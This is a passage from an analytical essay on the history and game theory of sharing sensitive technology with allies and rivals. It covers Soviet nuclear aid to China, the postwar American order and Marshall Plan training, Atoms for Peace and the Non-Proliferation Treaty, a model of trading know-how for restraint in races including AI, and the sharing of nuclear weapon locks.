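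*The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024) describes how Chinese scientists developed the hydrogen bomb without foreign help. In 1963 one group started from a Soviet design, the "layer cake", which alternates layers of bomb material and fusion fuel. It is unclear how they got the design, but it may have come through the 1957 agreement with the Soviet Union. After about a year they concluded that it could not lead to a true hydrogen bomb. Others searched years of *The New York Times* and *Pravda* for clues and found only a mention of a "brilliant idea" by the American physicist Edward Teller. China tested its first hydrogen device in December 1966, only 26 months after its first atomic bomb, a shorter gap than in any of the other four early nuclear states.

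Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the Soviet agreements, and that the withdrawal delayed the programme without stopping it. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* argues that Soviet aid hindered the programme in the longer term, because the Soviets delivered some things late, vaguely or not at all. Unfinished projects and the layer-cake bomb design did waste Chinese effort, but China also got an almost complete enrichment plant and thousands of trained people, which would have taken it years to produce alone. The sample bomb was probably less important. Without it, the Chinese designers had to do about three years of extra work, but others were still getting the enrichment plant to run during that time.

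### Which states share the bomb

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig has proposed a general explanation of such transfers. He studied sensitive nuclear assistance, which the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* defines as state-sponsored transfers of weapon designs, weapons-grade material, or plants for making that material to states without nuclear weapons. He starts from the premise that a new nuclear state threatens some countries more than others. It mainly constrains countries that could otherwise send forces there, because they now have to be more careful.

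Three predictions follow. A state that can project military power over the recipient should refuse to help, because helping would limit its own freedom of action. A state that cannot should be more willing, especially if the recipient's bomb would burden a common enemy. A state that depends on a superpower for its security should be less willing, because the superpower will object. Kroenig (2009) tested these predictions in *Exporting the Bomb* on a new dataset of sensitive transfers. The supplier's strategic position best predicted who gave help, and the data did not support the view that states help for money.

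French help for Israel in the 1950s and 1960s, one of the cases in Kroenig's book *Exporting the Bomb*, fits his theory well. France had no plans to send troops to Israel, and both countries regarded Nasser's Egypt, which was aiding the rebels in French Algeria, as an enemy. France went ahead despite American objections. The McMahon Act also fits, because the United States could send forces almost anywhere and so had the most to lose from any new nuclear state, even a friendly one. The theory doesn't cover the 1958 exchange between the United States and Britain, because Britain already had the bomb.

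Soviet aid to China, another case in the book, fits only in part. A Chinese bomb would certainly burden the United States, but the Soviet Union had a long border with China and a very large army, so under the theory it should have been among the last to help. The theory also can't easily explain the timing, because the border and the common enemy were the same in 1954, 1957 and 1959, while Soviet policy changed each time. Shen and Xia's explanation, that Khrushchev shared when he needed Mao's support at home and stopped when he did not, fits these dates much better. Another historian, Victor Gobarev, argued that Khrushchev came to fear Mao would turn the weapons on the Soviet Union. That would be closer to Kroenig's reasoning, but Shen and Xia doubt this account.

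The statistical result is also uncertain, because states have rarely given this kind of help and classifying one or two cases differently could change it. Kroenig's theory is probably better at identifying which states might share than at predicting when they will. The timing matters a great deal to the receiver. If China had received the sample bomb in 1958, before the shelling of Jinmen, Khrushchev could not have taken back what its scientists learned from it.

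## American institutions and technical aid for allies after 1945

After 1945 the United States paid for part of western Europe's recovery, trained European managers in American factories and joined institutions that gave weaker states some say in its policies. It did this when most of the continent was poor and could not defend itself. This differs from the pattern in the cases of Britain and China, which lost promised nuclear help once they had little left to offer.

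One explanation is strategic restraint, in which a strong state accepts limits on its own power so that weaker states will accept its order. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) describes three options for a state that has just won a major war: it can dominate the others, withdraw, or try to turn its advantage into a lasting order. The third appeals to it because "the leading state enters the postwar period sitting on a declining power base" (quoted by Nau in Jervis, Nau and Schweller, *Institutionalized Disagreement*). Rules that it makes at its peak may still favour it when it is weaker, so it takes less now than it could.

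Ikenberry acknowledges that weaker states have a reason to refuse, since if the leader's power is going to decline, they could wait and get better terms later. He answers that in the meantime they fear both domination and abandonment. Institutions ease both fears if they oblige the leader to consult weaker states and make it hard for the leader to leave.

Some invented figures show what each side gives up. Suppose that without rules, the states have 1 unit to divide each decade, and the leader's share falls steadily over five decades. With rules, the split is fixed and the states have 1.2 units to divide each decade, because they trade more and quarrel less.

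| Decade | Leader, no rules | Others, no rules | Leader, with rules | Others, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Total | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 |

Both sides gain overall, but only because of the extra 0.2 a decade. Without it, any gain for the leader would be a loss for the others, who would do better to wait. The commitment problem returns, because the leader would gain by breaking the rules in the first two decades and the others would gain by breaking them in the fifth. Ikenberry claims that institutions can hold both sides to the bargain.

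### 1815, 1919 and 1945

Ikenberry expects such a bargain when the gap in power is large and the states are democracies. A leader that is far ahead has more to offer in exchange for agreement, and weaker states have more to fear if there is no agreement. Democracies make more credible promises because outsiders can watch them decide and lobby them.

In 1815, after the wars against Napoleon, Britain was the leading power, and the great powers considered a general guarantee of one another's security. Ikenberry thinks the proposal failed mainly because the states could not make binding commitments. Russia's foreign policy, for instance, depended heavily on Tsar Alexander's changing ideas. In 1919 the main Western victors were democracies, and European leaders wanted an American security commitment. Ikenberry thinks a deal was within reach, and blames the failure on President Wilson's stubbornness,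 poor use of American power and quarrels among the allies. In 1945 the United States was much further ahead than in 1919, and European governments were eager for an agreement.

The comparison is suggestive, but both the gap in power and the number of democracies were greater in 1945 than in 1815, so three cases cannot show which of them mattered. The 1919 settlement fits the theory poorly, because it failed under fairly good conditions, largely because of one man. Nau objected that the gap in power and the type of state explain most of the outcome in Ikenberry's own account, which leaves little for the institutions to explain.

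The Cold War is a poor test, since a common enemy could have held the allies together without any binding. Ikenberry therefore relies on what happened after it ended. If fear of the Soviet Union had been the main bond, the alliances should have weakened after the Soviet collapse, and Germany and Japan might have begun to compete with the United States. Ikenberry (1998) argued in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* that binding explained why this had not happened. Schweller proposed a longer-term test in his exchange with Jervis and Nau. If members depart from the rules more often as the leader declines, the institutions mostly reflected its power.

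### What the United States built and taught

Between 1944 and 1951 the United States led the creation of most of the institutions in Ikenberry's account. The Bretton Woods conference of 1944 set up the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and a system of nearly fixed exchange rates. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade followed in 1947, the NATO alliance in 1949 and a security treaty with Japan in 1951.

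The historian Trachtenberg (2025), in *The Rules-Based International Order*, doubts that American leaders planned this order from the start. President Roosevelt wanted four great powers, including the Soviet Union, to police a world in which every other country, even France, would be disarmed. Trachtenberg also thinks the tariff agreement did little in its early years beyond giving governments a framework for negotiation. The security institutions, at least, owed a lot to the Cold War, which weakens the idea that the United States chose restraint because it expected to decline.

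The Marshall Plan sent about $130 billion (in 2010 prices) to 17 countries between 1948 and 1952 to rebuild Europe and stop the spread of communism. American officials expected European factories to catch up once the money had repaired the war damage. They changed their minds after a government survey of more than 200 factories in five countries showed that Europe was still using methods that had been common in America in the 1920s (Giorcelli, 2023, *Closing the Productivity Gap with the US*). James Silberman, the official in charge of productivity studies, concluded in 1949 that bad management was a more serious problem than war damage.

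The United States responded with the Productivity Program. Between 1952 and 1958, about 24,000 Europeans visited American companies on 1,500 study tours. A team of 15 to 20 managers from one industry usually travelled for four to six weeks, spending about three days a week in factories and three on travel and reports. The organisers picked plants of a size that European firms could hope to reach in ten years. The visitors learned how to standardise jobs, handle workers and improve a production process step by step. Their hosts showed them current methods but sometimes held back the latest ones. American experts then visited the managers' firms in Europe for up to three years after the tours.

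Firms could also borrow money to buy American machines that were not on sale in Europe. One American bottle washer cleaned and sterilised up to 200 bottles a minute, while a European machine took three minutes to wash 50 and did not sterilise them.

### Training compared with machines

A budget cut in Italy makes it possible to compare two kinds of American help, management training and machines. Giorcelli (2019), in *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, studied the 6,065 small and medium-sized manufacturers in five regions that were eligible to apply for either or both. Of these, 3,624 applied. In December 1951, after officials had reviewed the applications, the United States cut the budget, largely because of the Korean War, and only firms in one province of each region received anything. Giorcelli compared these firms with those that had applied for the same help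 and lost it through the cut, following both groups from five years before the programme to 15 years after. The two groups had been very similar beforehand.

The table shows productivity gains relative to similar applicants that received nothing. The figures for machines alone come from a 2016 draft of Giorcelli's *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* and may differ slightly from the published ones.

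| What the firm received | Gain in productivity | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Management training | 15% after one year, 49.3% after 15 years | Still growing after 15 years |
| Machines | 8.7% after five years, 19.8% after ten | No further gain after about ten years |
| Both | 12.1 points more over 15 years than the two separate gains added together | Large and lasting |
| Neither | The basis for comparison | |

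Training also helped firms survive. After 15 years, 90 per cent of the firms whose managers had trained in America were still in business, against 68 per cent of their comparison group, according to Microeconomic Insights' *How management practices drive firms' performance in the long run*. More than 90 per cent had adopted the new practices within three years and were still using them after 15. They maintained their machines regularly, kept track of orders and trained their own staff. Better results then made it easier for them to borrow and invest.

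Giorcelli's *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfer* suggests that the gains from machines stopped after ten years because the machines lasted about that long and nobody nearby knew how to repair foreign ones. The firms that gained most from machines alone were already more productive, which fits absorptive capacity. The results also provide much better evidence than the Bucy task force had for ranking teaching above product sales, though for simple manufacturing rather than jet engines or semiconductors.

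Neighbouring firms learned almost nothing from the trained firms, which had no reason to teach competitors. Of the managers who had visited America, 88 per cent still worked for the same firm 15 years later. This might mildly reassure a leading state that worries about its allies passing know-how to a rival. But the evidence comes from small Italian companies whose methods no foreign intelligence service was trying to learn.

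The effect of the aid on the American lead is harder to measure. In 1951 the American host firms were 52 per cent more productive than the Italian firms they taught. Giorcelli found that over the next ten years productivity grew 7.8 per cent more in the Italian firms than in their hosts. In her conclusion she calls this a yearly figure, which seems unlikely, since the Italian firms would then have overtaken their hosts within about six years. She treats the comparison as a correlation because the hosts were not chosen at random. In western Europe as a whole, productivity growth rose from 0.85 per cent a year between 1948 and 1952 to 3 per cent between 1952 and 1958, while American growth barely changed, from 2.6 to 2.5 per cent. Many other things affected these figures, but there is no sign that teaching Europeans slowed American growth.

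### Whether the institutions bound anyone

Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's book but rejected its central idea, arguing that a strong state can always break the rules when enough is at stake. He wrote that institutions "cannot be both autonomous and capable of binding strong states" (quoted in Nau), because institutions that a strong state controls bind only weak states, and independent ones have no means of binding strong states.

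Schweller gives several examples of Washington ignoring its allies. President Eisenhower refused to support Britain and France when they attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal in 1956. President Kennedy changed NATO's strategy for a war in Europe against allied opposition, and President Nixon opened relations with China without consulting Japan. Glaser (2019) agrees with Schweller but thinks these examples miss the main point, which is whether weak states can trust institutions to protect them from the leader. He prefers the case of West Germany. After the war, British and French leaders did not believe that a purely European institution could restrain a recovered Germany, so they wanted American power in Europe as well.

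Glaser adds that strong states care less about later costs than about present gains. With the invented figures above, a leader that values each decade half as much as the one before would value the rules at 1.28 and domination at 1.39, so it would never make the bargain.

NATO seems to have protected the allies against abandonment by the United States better than against domination. Trachtenberg points out that the United States kept a separate military command in Europe so that it could act without the alliance, and was ready to act alone over Berlin between 1958 and 1962. The allies could still frustrate American plans. In 1950 they resisted the demand for rapid German rearmament, and in 1954 France rejected the European army that Eisenhower wanted. But Trachtenberg attributes this influence to America's need for willing partners against the Soviet Union, a need it would have had even without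 NATO. He accepts, however, that a formal alliance of many countries made it harder for the United States to leave.

In the exchange with Nau and Schweller, Robert Jervis offered the best defence of institutions, arguing that even if they cannot stop a strong state at the moment of decision, they may already have changed what it wants and what it can do. He thought Germany had no nuclear weapons largely because NATO had met many of its needs for security and status. Schweller replied that this claim was very hard to disprove, since Jervis could always say there would have been more violations without the institutions.

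Glaser's simpler explanation is that the allies feared the Soviet Union far more than the United States, and thought Americans had little interest in exploiting them. This also explains the technical aid, because a more productive Italy was a stronger partner against the Soviet Union. The United States could therefore gain from Italy's progress even if Italy gained more. The Marshall Plan is good evidence that know-how can be taught, but it provides little evidence about whether a leading state should teach a rival.

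### Binding a rival

In an alliance, the leader can punish a state that breaks the rules by threatening to withdraw its protection. That threat would not work on a rival, which would welcome the departure of American troops. A similar arrangement with a rival would require it to depend on the leader for something else that the leader could stop supplying, and the leader to depend on the rival for something too. Trade does not seem to be enough. Glaser notes that China joined the World Trade Organization and grew much richer, while its tensions with the United States increased and its government became more authoritarian.

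Each side would also need to see what the other was doing. Foreign governments can follow American debates in Congress and the newspapers, but outsiders can't follow a closed state's debates in this way. Soviet secrecy was one of the main obstacles to the Baruch Plan. The stakes would also have to be fairly low, because Schweller's objection is strongest where breaking the rules could decide a war. Binding a rival is therefore more plausible for civilian technology than for weapons, unless violating the rules on weapons would take long enough for the other side to respond.

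Ikenberry argues that Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany inside NATO partly because Western institutions limited American power and made it less likely that the West would take advantage of them. But the Soviet Union was weak by then and had few alternatives. Schweller cited NATO's later enlargement as evidence that the United States was not bound at all. Trachtenberg thinks peace with the Soviet Union rested on an understanding that each side would respect the other's power and interests, and had little to do with liberal institutions.

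### Whether the United States still accepts the limits

Ikenberry conceded in *Why the Liberal World Order Will Survive* that the American order was in crisis, but denied in *Why American Power Endures* (2022) that it was in decline. Trachtenberg's article opens with Vice President J. D. Vance's speech at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, in which Vance told the Europeans that he worried less about Russia or China than about their own retreat from shared values. Friedrich Merz, soon to be Germany's chancellor, spoke of an "epochal rupture" with the United States. Trachtenberg thinks the Trump administration clearly does not accept the idea of a rules-based order, which the previous administration had invoked hundreds of times.

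If an election can remove the limits, they depended on the wishes of whoever governed in Washington, much as Schweller argued. Ikenberry's reasoning still implies that dropping them would hurt the leading state. In the invented example, a leader that abandons the rules after the third decade gets 0.50 and then 0.40 instead of 0.66. It holds back while it is strongest and then loses the benefits it was waiting for.

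## Civil nuclear technology in exchange for restraint

The Baruch Plan would have barred the United States and the Soviet Union from having nuclear weapons, but by the early 1950s both had them. A narrower deal with other states was still possible. States with nuclear weapons could offer reactors, fuel and training for civil use to states that promised not to build bombs, although civil and military nuclear technology rely on much of the same knowledge.

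President Eisenhower offered this exchange in his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations in December 1953. He proposed an international agency for peaceful nuclear energy, and the next year Congress loosened the McMahon Act so that Americans could help other countries with reactors. The Soviet Union was sceptical at first. CISAC's *Institutions and Organizations* summarises research by David Holloway, who found that Moscow joined the talks because it wanted political influence and scientific contacts, and did not want the United States to dominate civil nuclear energy. Moscow also backed India and other developing countries when they opposed inspections.

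The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. Robert L. Brown's *Controlling the 'Absolute Weapon'* explains that the agency both helps members with civil projects and runs safeguards, which are checks that a state is not diverting material from civil plants to weapons. *Cooperative Oversight of Dangerous Technologies* argues that trade in civil nuclear technology could not exist without safeguards, and that the only substitute would be international ownership of the kind proposed in 1946. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had rejected inspection of nationally owned plants as too weak, but the United States adopted it because no government would accept international ownership.

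In 1963 President Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear states could grow enormously within a decade. By the end of 1966 Washington and Moscow had agreed that a treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons to states without them. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe how the other states then won something in return. American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of the states that objected to the draft could build a bomb within ten years. These states disliked a permanent division between states with the bomb and states without it, and feared that signing would hold back their economies.

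The two superpowers began revising the draft in the second half of 1967, and the UN General Assembly approved the Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1968. Article III requires non-nuclear states to accept IAEA safeguards, which must not hamper their economic or technological development. Article IV commits all parties to "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses. The nuclear states also promised to work towards disarmament but set no date.

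Whether this was a trade is open to argument. Dane Swango, whom Stafford and Trager cite as a critic of their reading, argued in 2014 that the United States did not commit in 1968 to helping states that renounced the bomb, and it went on helping some that stayed outside the treaty. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009) examined more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that suppliers mostly helped allies, the enemies of their enemies and fellow democracies, with very little sign that concern about proliferation explained their choices. For most of those years, then, suppliers were not using civil help mainly to obtain restraint.

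In 1974, India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Most major suppliers then began to require recipients to join non-proliferation agreements. Stafford and Trager cite evidence that the prospect of civil nuclear help persuaded some states to sign.

### Whether civil help spread the bomb

Critics of Atoms for Peace had feared an explosion like India's. Civil programmes train scientists in skills that a weapons programme needs, and power reactors produce plutonium as a by-product. A civil programme can also create a bureaucracy with an interest in the bomb, or give a government a respectable reason to buy equipment for making bomb material.

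In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) used his data on civil nuclear agreements and found that states that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to end up with a bomb, especially if they faced military threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk, and he concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), in *Correspondence*, replied to him in the same journal. Kroenig's statistical analysis had suggested a narrower cause, sensitive assistance. But when Bowen, Tariq and Weisfeiler, in *Nuclear Assistance Does Not Cause Nuclear Proliferation*, reran that analysis with fuller measures of what each state could do by itself, the effect of the assistance disappeared. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's technical aid, which earlier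 studies had ignored. They found that states receiving aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which covers making and reprocessing reactor fuel, were more likely to pursue weapons.

Cause is hard to establish in all these studies. A government that is thinking about a bomb has an extra reason to ask for reactors and training, so the ambition may have led to the help rather than the other way round. Controlling for military threats and wealth only partly solves this, because nobody can measure a secret ambition.

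Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that states running or building power reactors were not significantly more likely than others to seek nuclear weapons. Among states with a weapons programme, those with nuclear energy were not significantly more likely to succeed. Miller accepts that reactors make a bomb technically easier to build, but thinks that their political effects make proliferation less likely. A state with reactors buys from foreign firms, has visible sites and usually admits inspectors, so foreign intelligence is more likely to notice a hidden programme. It also has more to lose from sanctions if its power stations depend on imported fuel.

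There is also evidence that foreign contact can hold a weapons programme back. Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, used Tito's Yugoslavia to argue that civil cooperation gives scientists in a badly run programme more chances to leave or object.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a supplier can cut off a power station's fuel and parts but cannot take back the training it has given physicists. Fuhrmann also found that states that signed the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. Civil help probably made the bomb easier to build, while the treaty, with its inspections and threat of sanctions, probably made states less willing to try. Trager (2022) notes in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that scholars still disagree about whether the arrangement did more harm than good. About forty states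 could build nuclear weapons and only nine have them, but alliances and security guarantees account for some of that restraint.

### A model of the bargain

Stafford and Trager turned the idea into a mathematical model. They had artificial intelligence in mind, but the model fits any race towards a decisive breakthrough in which smaller advances are useful along the way. Their paper is a draft marked preliminary, although GovAI, the research organisation that released it, labels it a journal article. In 2026, GovAI's *International institutions and agreements* still listed only the July 2022 version.

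Two states each have a stock of knowledge counted in whole units, and the leader starts some units ahead. Each period goes as follows.

1. Each state decides whether to do research, at a cost of 1.
2. A state that does research makes a discovery with probability ν, which adds one unit to its stock. Whether or not it discovers anything, it causes an accident with probability φ. An accident costs both states λ, whoever caused it.
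3. If a discovery goes beyond what either state knew before, it has a probability θ of being the breakthrough, which ends the race. Nobody knows in advance how many units the breakthrough will take.
4. If the race goes on, the state that is ahead chooses how many of its extra units to give the other. It can give none, some or all of them. Units received in this way carry no risk of accident, because the leader has already tested them.

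A unit that only the leader knows is worth α to the leader in every later period. If the leader shares it, the unit is worth α/2 to each state, so the leader loses α/2 a period for ever. After the breakthrough, the winner gains τ in every period and the loser loses κ. Both states value the next period at δ times the present one.

Without a deal, either both states do research until one reaches the breakthrough, or the laggard drops out of the race for good once it has fallen too far behind.

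Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it keeps that discovery and gives the laggard one older unit of technology, so the gap never changes. If the leader makes a discovery without handing over a unit, or the laggard does research, sharing ends permanently and the race begins.

The leader can be certain of reaching the breakthrough first, and the laggard receives a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one state is experimenting. The arrangement needs no court to enforce it, since each state complies only as long as racing would leave it worse off.

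### Why cash can fail where sharing works

The leader could pay the laggard to stay out of the race, but the payments would have to continue for as long as the laggard stayed out, because a laggard paid in full at the start could take the money and race anyway.

Continuing payments have a subtler weakness. The leader keeps making discoveries without sharing them, so the gap widens. Suppose a laggard ten units behind would give up racing even without payment. Once the gap reaches ten, the leader has no reason to pay. At nine, the laggard knows the payments are about to stop and prefers to start racing while it still has some chance. A leader that expects this will not pay at nine either. The same reasoning applies at every smaller gap, so the laggard does not accept the first payment.

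Sharing avoids this because the gap stays the same. The laggard's threat to start racing is as strong after fifty periods as at the start, so the leader still has a reason to keep its side of the deal. This is a commitment problem in which the leader is the one who might break its promise, and the remedy resembles the staged trade that could protect a leader from a laggard's broken promises.

Cash can work when discoveries are rare, because payments then last so long on average that the laggard accepts them even if they will eventually end. For some parameter values, cash works where sharing does not. Sharing has the advantage when small discoveries come quickly and the breakthrough is far off. Stafford and Trager also mention letting the laggard use the technology without learning how it works, but they do not model it.

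### What the right gap depends on

In the model, a leader that is far enough ahead can avoid a race only when small advances bring modest gains.

The model's main example uses δ = 0.95, a discovery chance of 0.4, a breakthrough chance of 0.1 for each new discovery, an expected accident cost of 0.25 for each state doing research, a gain of 0.9 per advance, a prize of 1 and a loss of 4. The table gives each state's expected total payoff from future research under the model's rules, excluding the value of what it already knows. The leader's figures apply just after a discovery, when the leader has to decide whether to hand over a unit.

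| Gap in units | Laggard, if it keeps the deal | Laggard, if it races | Leader, if it shares | Leader, if it stops sharing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 37.2 | 33.9 | Laggard refuses |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 37.2 | 36.3 | Both agree |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 37.2 | 37.7 | Leader refuses |

A laggard one unit behind has a good chance of overtaking the leader, so it races. When the gap is three units or more, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it prefers not to share its discoveries. Both sides prefer to trade technology for restraint only when the gap is two units. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

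Whether the effect appears depends on α, the gain from each small advance. A laggard with no hope of winning still benefits from its own discoveries, because it gets half the value of each unit it learns. In the example, a period of research brings it an average of 3.8 times α, at a cost of 1 for the research and 0.25 for accidents. It therefore gives up if α is below about 0.33, with or without a deal. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect.

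| Gain per advance (α) | Outcome, with the other numbers unchanged |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | A laggard far enough behind stops racing, even without a deal |
| 0.4 | A deal holds at any gap of two or more |
| 0.7 | A deal holds at gaps of two and three |
| 0.9 | A deal holds only at a gap of two |
| 1.1 | No gap allows a deal |

When α is 0.4, the laggard would race for ever, but the leader is willing to share however far ahead it is, because it loses little by giving away a unit and sharing protects it from the laggard's accidents. When α is above 0.5, that protection is no longer worth the loss. The leader's only other reason to share is fear of being overtaken, which fades as the gap grows, so a leader that is far ahead stops sharing.

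Higher stakes can make a deal easier. If losing the race means a loss of 1 a period instead of 4, the leader refuses a deal at every gap because losing would not hurt it enough. If the loss is 10 a period, a deal is possible at gaps of three and four. The laggard must then be further behind before it gives up such a valuable race, but the leader also still fears losing at larger gaps.

Accidents matter as much as the gap. With the original numbers but no accidents, the laggard refuses at gaps of one and two and the leader refuses from two upwards, so the deal fails at every gap. As in the break-even rule, the shared hazard is what can make sharing worthwhile for a leader with a steady lead.

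Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. They argue that the superpowers made concessions because several states were close to a bomb, and that most other states signed because they were not too close. The first claim is convincing, because the concessions came after the states close to a bomb objected. But no state was about to overtake the superpowers, which already had thousands of warheads. The superpowers mainly feared the dangers of a world with many more nuclear states, and Article IV offered civil help even to countries decades away from a bomb. That looks more like the case in which the leader shares to reduce a common hazard, however far behind the others are.

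### How much depends on the assumptions

In the model, knowledge comes in equal units that both sides can recognise. Real know-how does not, so two governments would probably disagree about whether a transfer was worth as much as the discovery it was supposed to match. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could instead hand over everything it knew up to a certain date, or release agreed milestones on a schedule.

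A rule based on dates fixes the calendar lag but not the capability gap. If the leader shares everything more than two years old and makes one discovery a year, the laggard stays two units behind. If the leader speeds up to two discoveries a year, the gap grows to four units, and in the main example the leader would stop sharing at a gap of three. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models restraint between two countries developing AI, measures the lag in months instead, and its follower starts six months behind.

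Stafford and Trager also assume that the two states make discoveries at the same rate when they race, so the gap has no tendency to widen or shrink. A technology with compounding returns would break this assumption. A leader that expected its lead to grow would have less to fear from a race, and would probably stop sharing at a smaller gap.

In the model, the laggard learns only from its own research or from what the leader gives it. But a laggard can also steal knowledge, as the Soviet bomb programme did. Such leaks make a leader keener on a deal and a laggard less interested. Suppose that spying raises the discovery chance of whichever state is behind from 0.4 to 0.5 in a race, and that the spying stops under the deal. The leader in the main example would then share at any gap, because it could no longer rely on staying ahead. The laggard would refuse until it was about nine units behind,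 because racing would be much more attractive to it than before. *Agreements Have a Clock* does allow knowledge to spread to the follower, until the follower takes the lead.

Sharing can sometimes work even when the leader cannot fully monitor the laggard's research. In one extension of Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's older discoveries. It cannot profit from its secret knowledge without revealing it, and an accident would expose the research. For some parameter values, the laggard would gain by cheating, so the leader never agrees to share. In other cases, such as when the breakthrough is far off or accidents are likely, the laggard would rather save the cost of research than cheat.

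In another extension, the laggard cannot see whether the leader has discovered anything, so the leader hands over one unit at fixed intervals. This can also work, but a run of bad luck may leave the leader with nothing to hand over. Because the laggard cannot tell bad luck from cheating, the deal then collapses even though nobody broke it.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a less encouraging result for AI companies that agree to slow down. If they agree to go at half speed and cheating takes six months to detect, a company that cheats gains a lasting three-month lead before the others react. When the risk of disaster is low relative to the profits from speed, any delay in detection makes an agreement to slow down fail. When the risk is high enough, the agreement holds however long detection takes. Better monitoring can therefore decide whether an agreement holds only when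 the risk is between those two levels.

Stafford and Trager assume two players, with the five recognised nuclear states on one side and everyone else on the other. This fits the treaty badly. Suppliers competed with each other, and some of the studies Miller reviews found that this competition led them to attach weaker conditions to exports. A laggard that can get the same help from another supplier has no reason to give anything up for it. A laggard may also refuse terms it would otherwise accept if its neighbour refuses them.

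The hardest assumption to accept is that the laggard lets the leader reach the breakthrough alone. In the main example this takes 25 periods on average, after which the laggard loses 4 every period forever. It agrees only because racing would probably end the same way and leave it worse off. It has no other option in the model because neither state can attack or sabotage the other, and Stafford and Trager leave both possibilities for later work. A laggard that expects a sudden and permanent loss of power has the motive for preventive war that Fearon described. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) have modelled transfers of dual-use technology between a leader and a laggard that can both spend on arms, which is closer to the position of real rivals.

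To reassure the laggard, the leader could also promise to share the benefits of the breakthrough. But once the leader has won, the laggard can no longer threaten to race, and nothing in the deal would make the leader keep its promise. Non-nuclear states had a similar complaint after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. They had given up the bomb in return for civil nuclear help and a promise of disarmament, and could do little to enforce that promise except threaten to leave the treaty.

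## Weapon locks and missile defence offered to the Soviet Union, 1961 to 1986

In the early 1960s the United States let the Soviet Union know how to stop nuclear weapons from being fired without orders. The Soviet Union gave up nothing in return, whereas states that received civil nuclear help were supposed to give up the bomb. Two decades later President Reagan offered the Soviet Union much more, a share in a defence against nuclear missiles, but the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev said he could not take the offer seriously.

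### A lock that a rival could copy

By 1961 the United States had nuclear weapons spread across western Europe, some on its allies' aircraft and missiles. President Kennedy and his adviser McGeorge Bundy worried so much about who might fire them that they stopped sending more until there were plans to lock them. Documents from the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, show that officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a deranged soldier might try to fire one.

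The lock, called a permissive action link, needs a code that senior commanders withhold until they decide to fire. Kennedy's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (June 1962) committed the US government to buying these locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held it.

American locks could not stop a Soviet commander from starting a nuclear war on his own. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech at the University of Michigan. Officials hoped that Moscow would adopt the idea. McNaughton explained the principle but not the circuits, which was enough because the early locks were fairly simple. Soviet engineers could design, install and test their own without showing anything to the Americans.

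In the break-even rule, a Soviet lock lowers the shared hazard, h, and barely changes the leader's share of the future, S, because a lock does not make a warhead more destructive. But the benefit is also small. If S is 0.70 and sharing cuts the chance of a shared disaster from 5 per cent to 4, the United States gains only if sharing lowers S by less than about 0.007. A safety method that gave the Soviet Union even a slight military advantage, or made its commanders bolder with their weapons, could therefore leave the United States worse off.

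It is hard to say how much the speech achieved. The Soviet Union later had locks too, but it had its own reasons to want control over its officers and might have built them anyway.

### When the lock is part of the bomb

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding used this episode as one of four cases in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), which asks why the United States has shared nuclear safety and security methods with some states and not with others. The other cases are Russia after the Soviet collapse, China in the 1990s, and Pakistan after its 1998 nuclear tests. Ding argues that much depends on how complex the method is. A leader can share a simple method by talking about it openly. Complex methods involve tacit know-how, so engineers from both countries have to work together for a long time, close to the most secret parts of a weapon.

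A Columbia University explanation of later locks quotes a weapons designer who compared bypassing one to taking out a patient's tonsils from the wrong end. A lock that hard to reach has to be designed into the weapon, so an American engineer helping with one would need to know how the other country's bomb was laid out. The foreign engineers would learn something about American bombs from the advice. Each side might also learn how to defeat the other's locks or disable its weapons.

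Cooperation went furthest with Russia. American and Soviet weapons scientists had met in 1988, when each side measured one of the other's underground tests, and their laboratory directors exchanged visits in 1992. By the end of 1994 the two governments had agreed to exchange technical information on the safety and security of warheads. Russia was also poor, and both governments feared that its nuclear material would be stolen.

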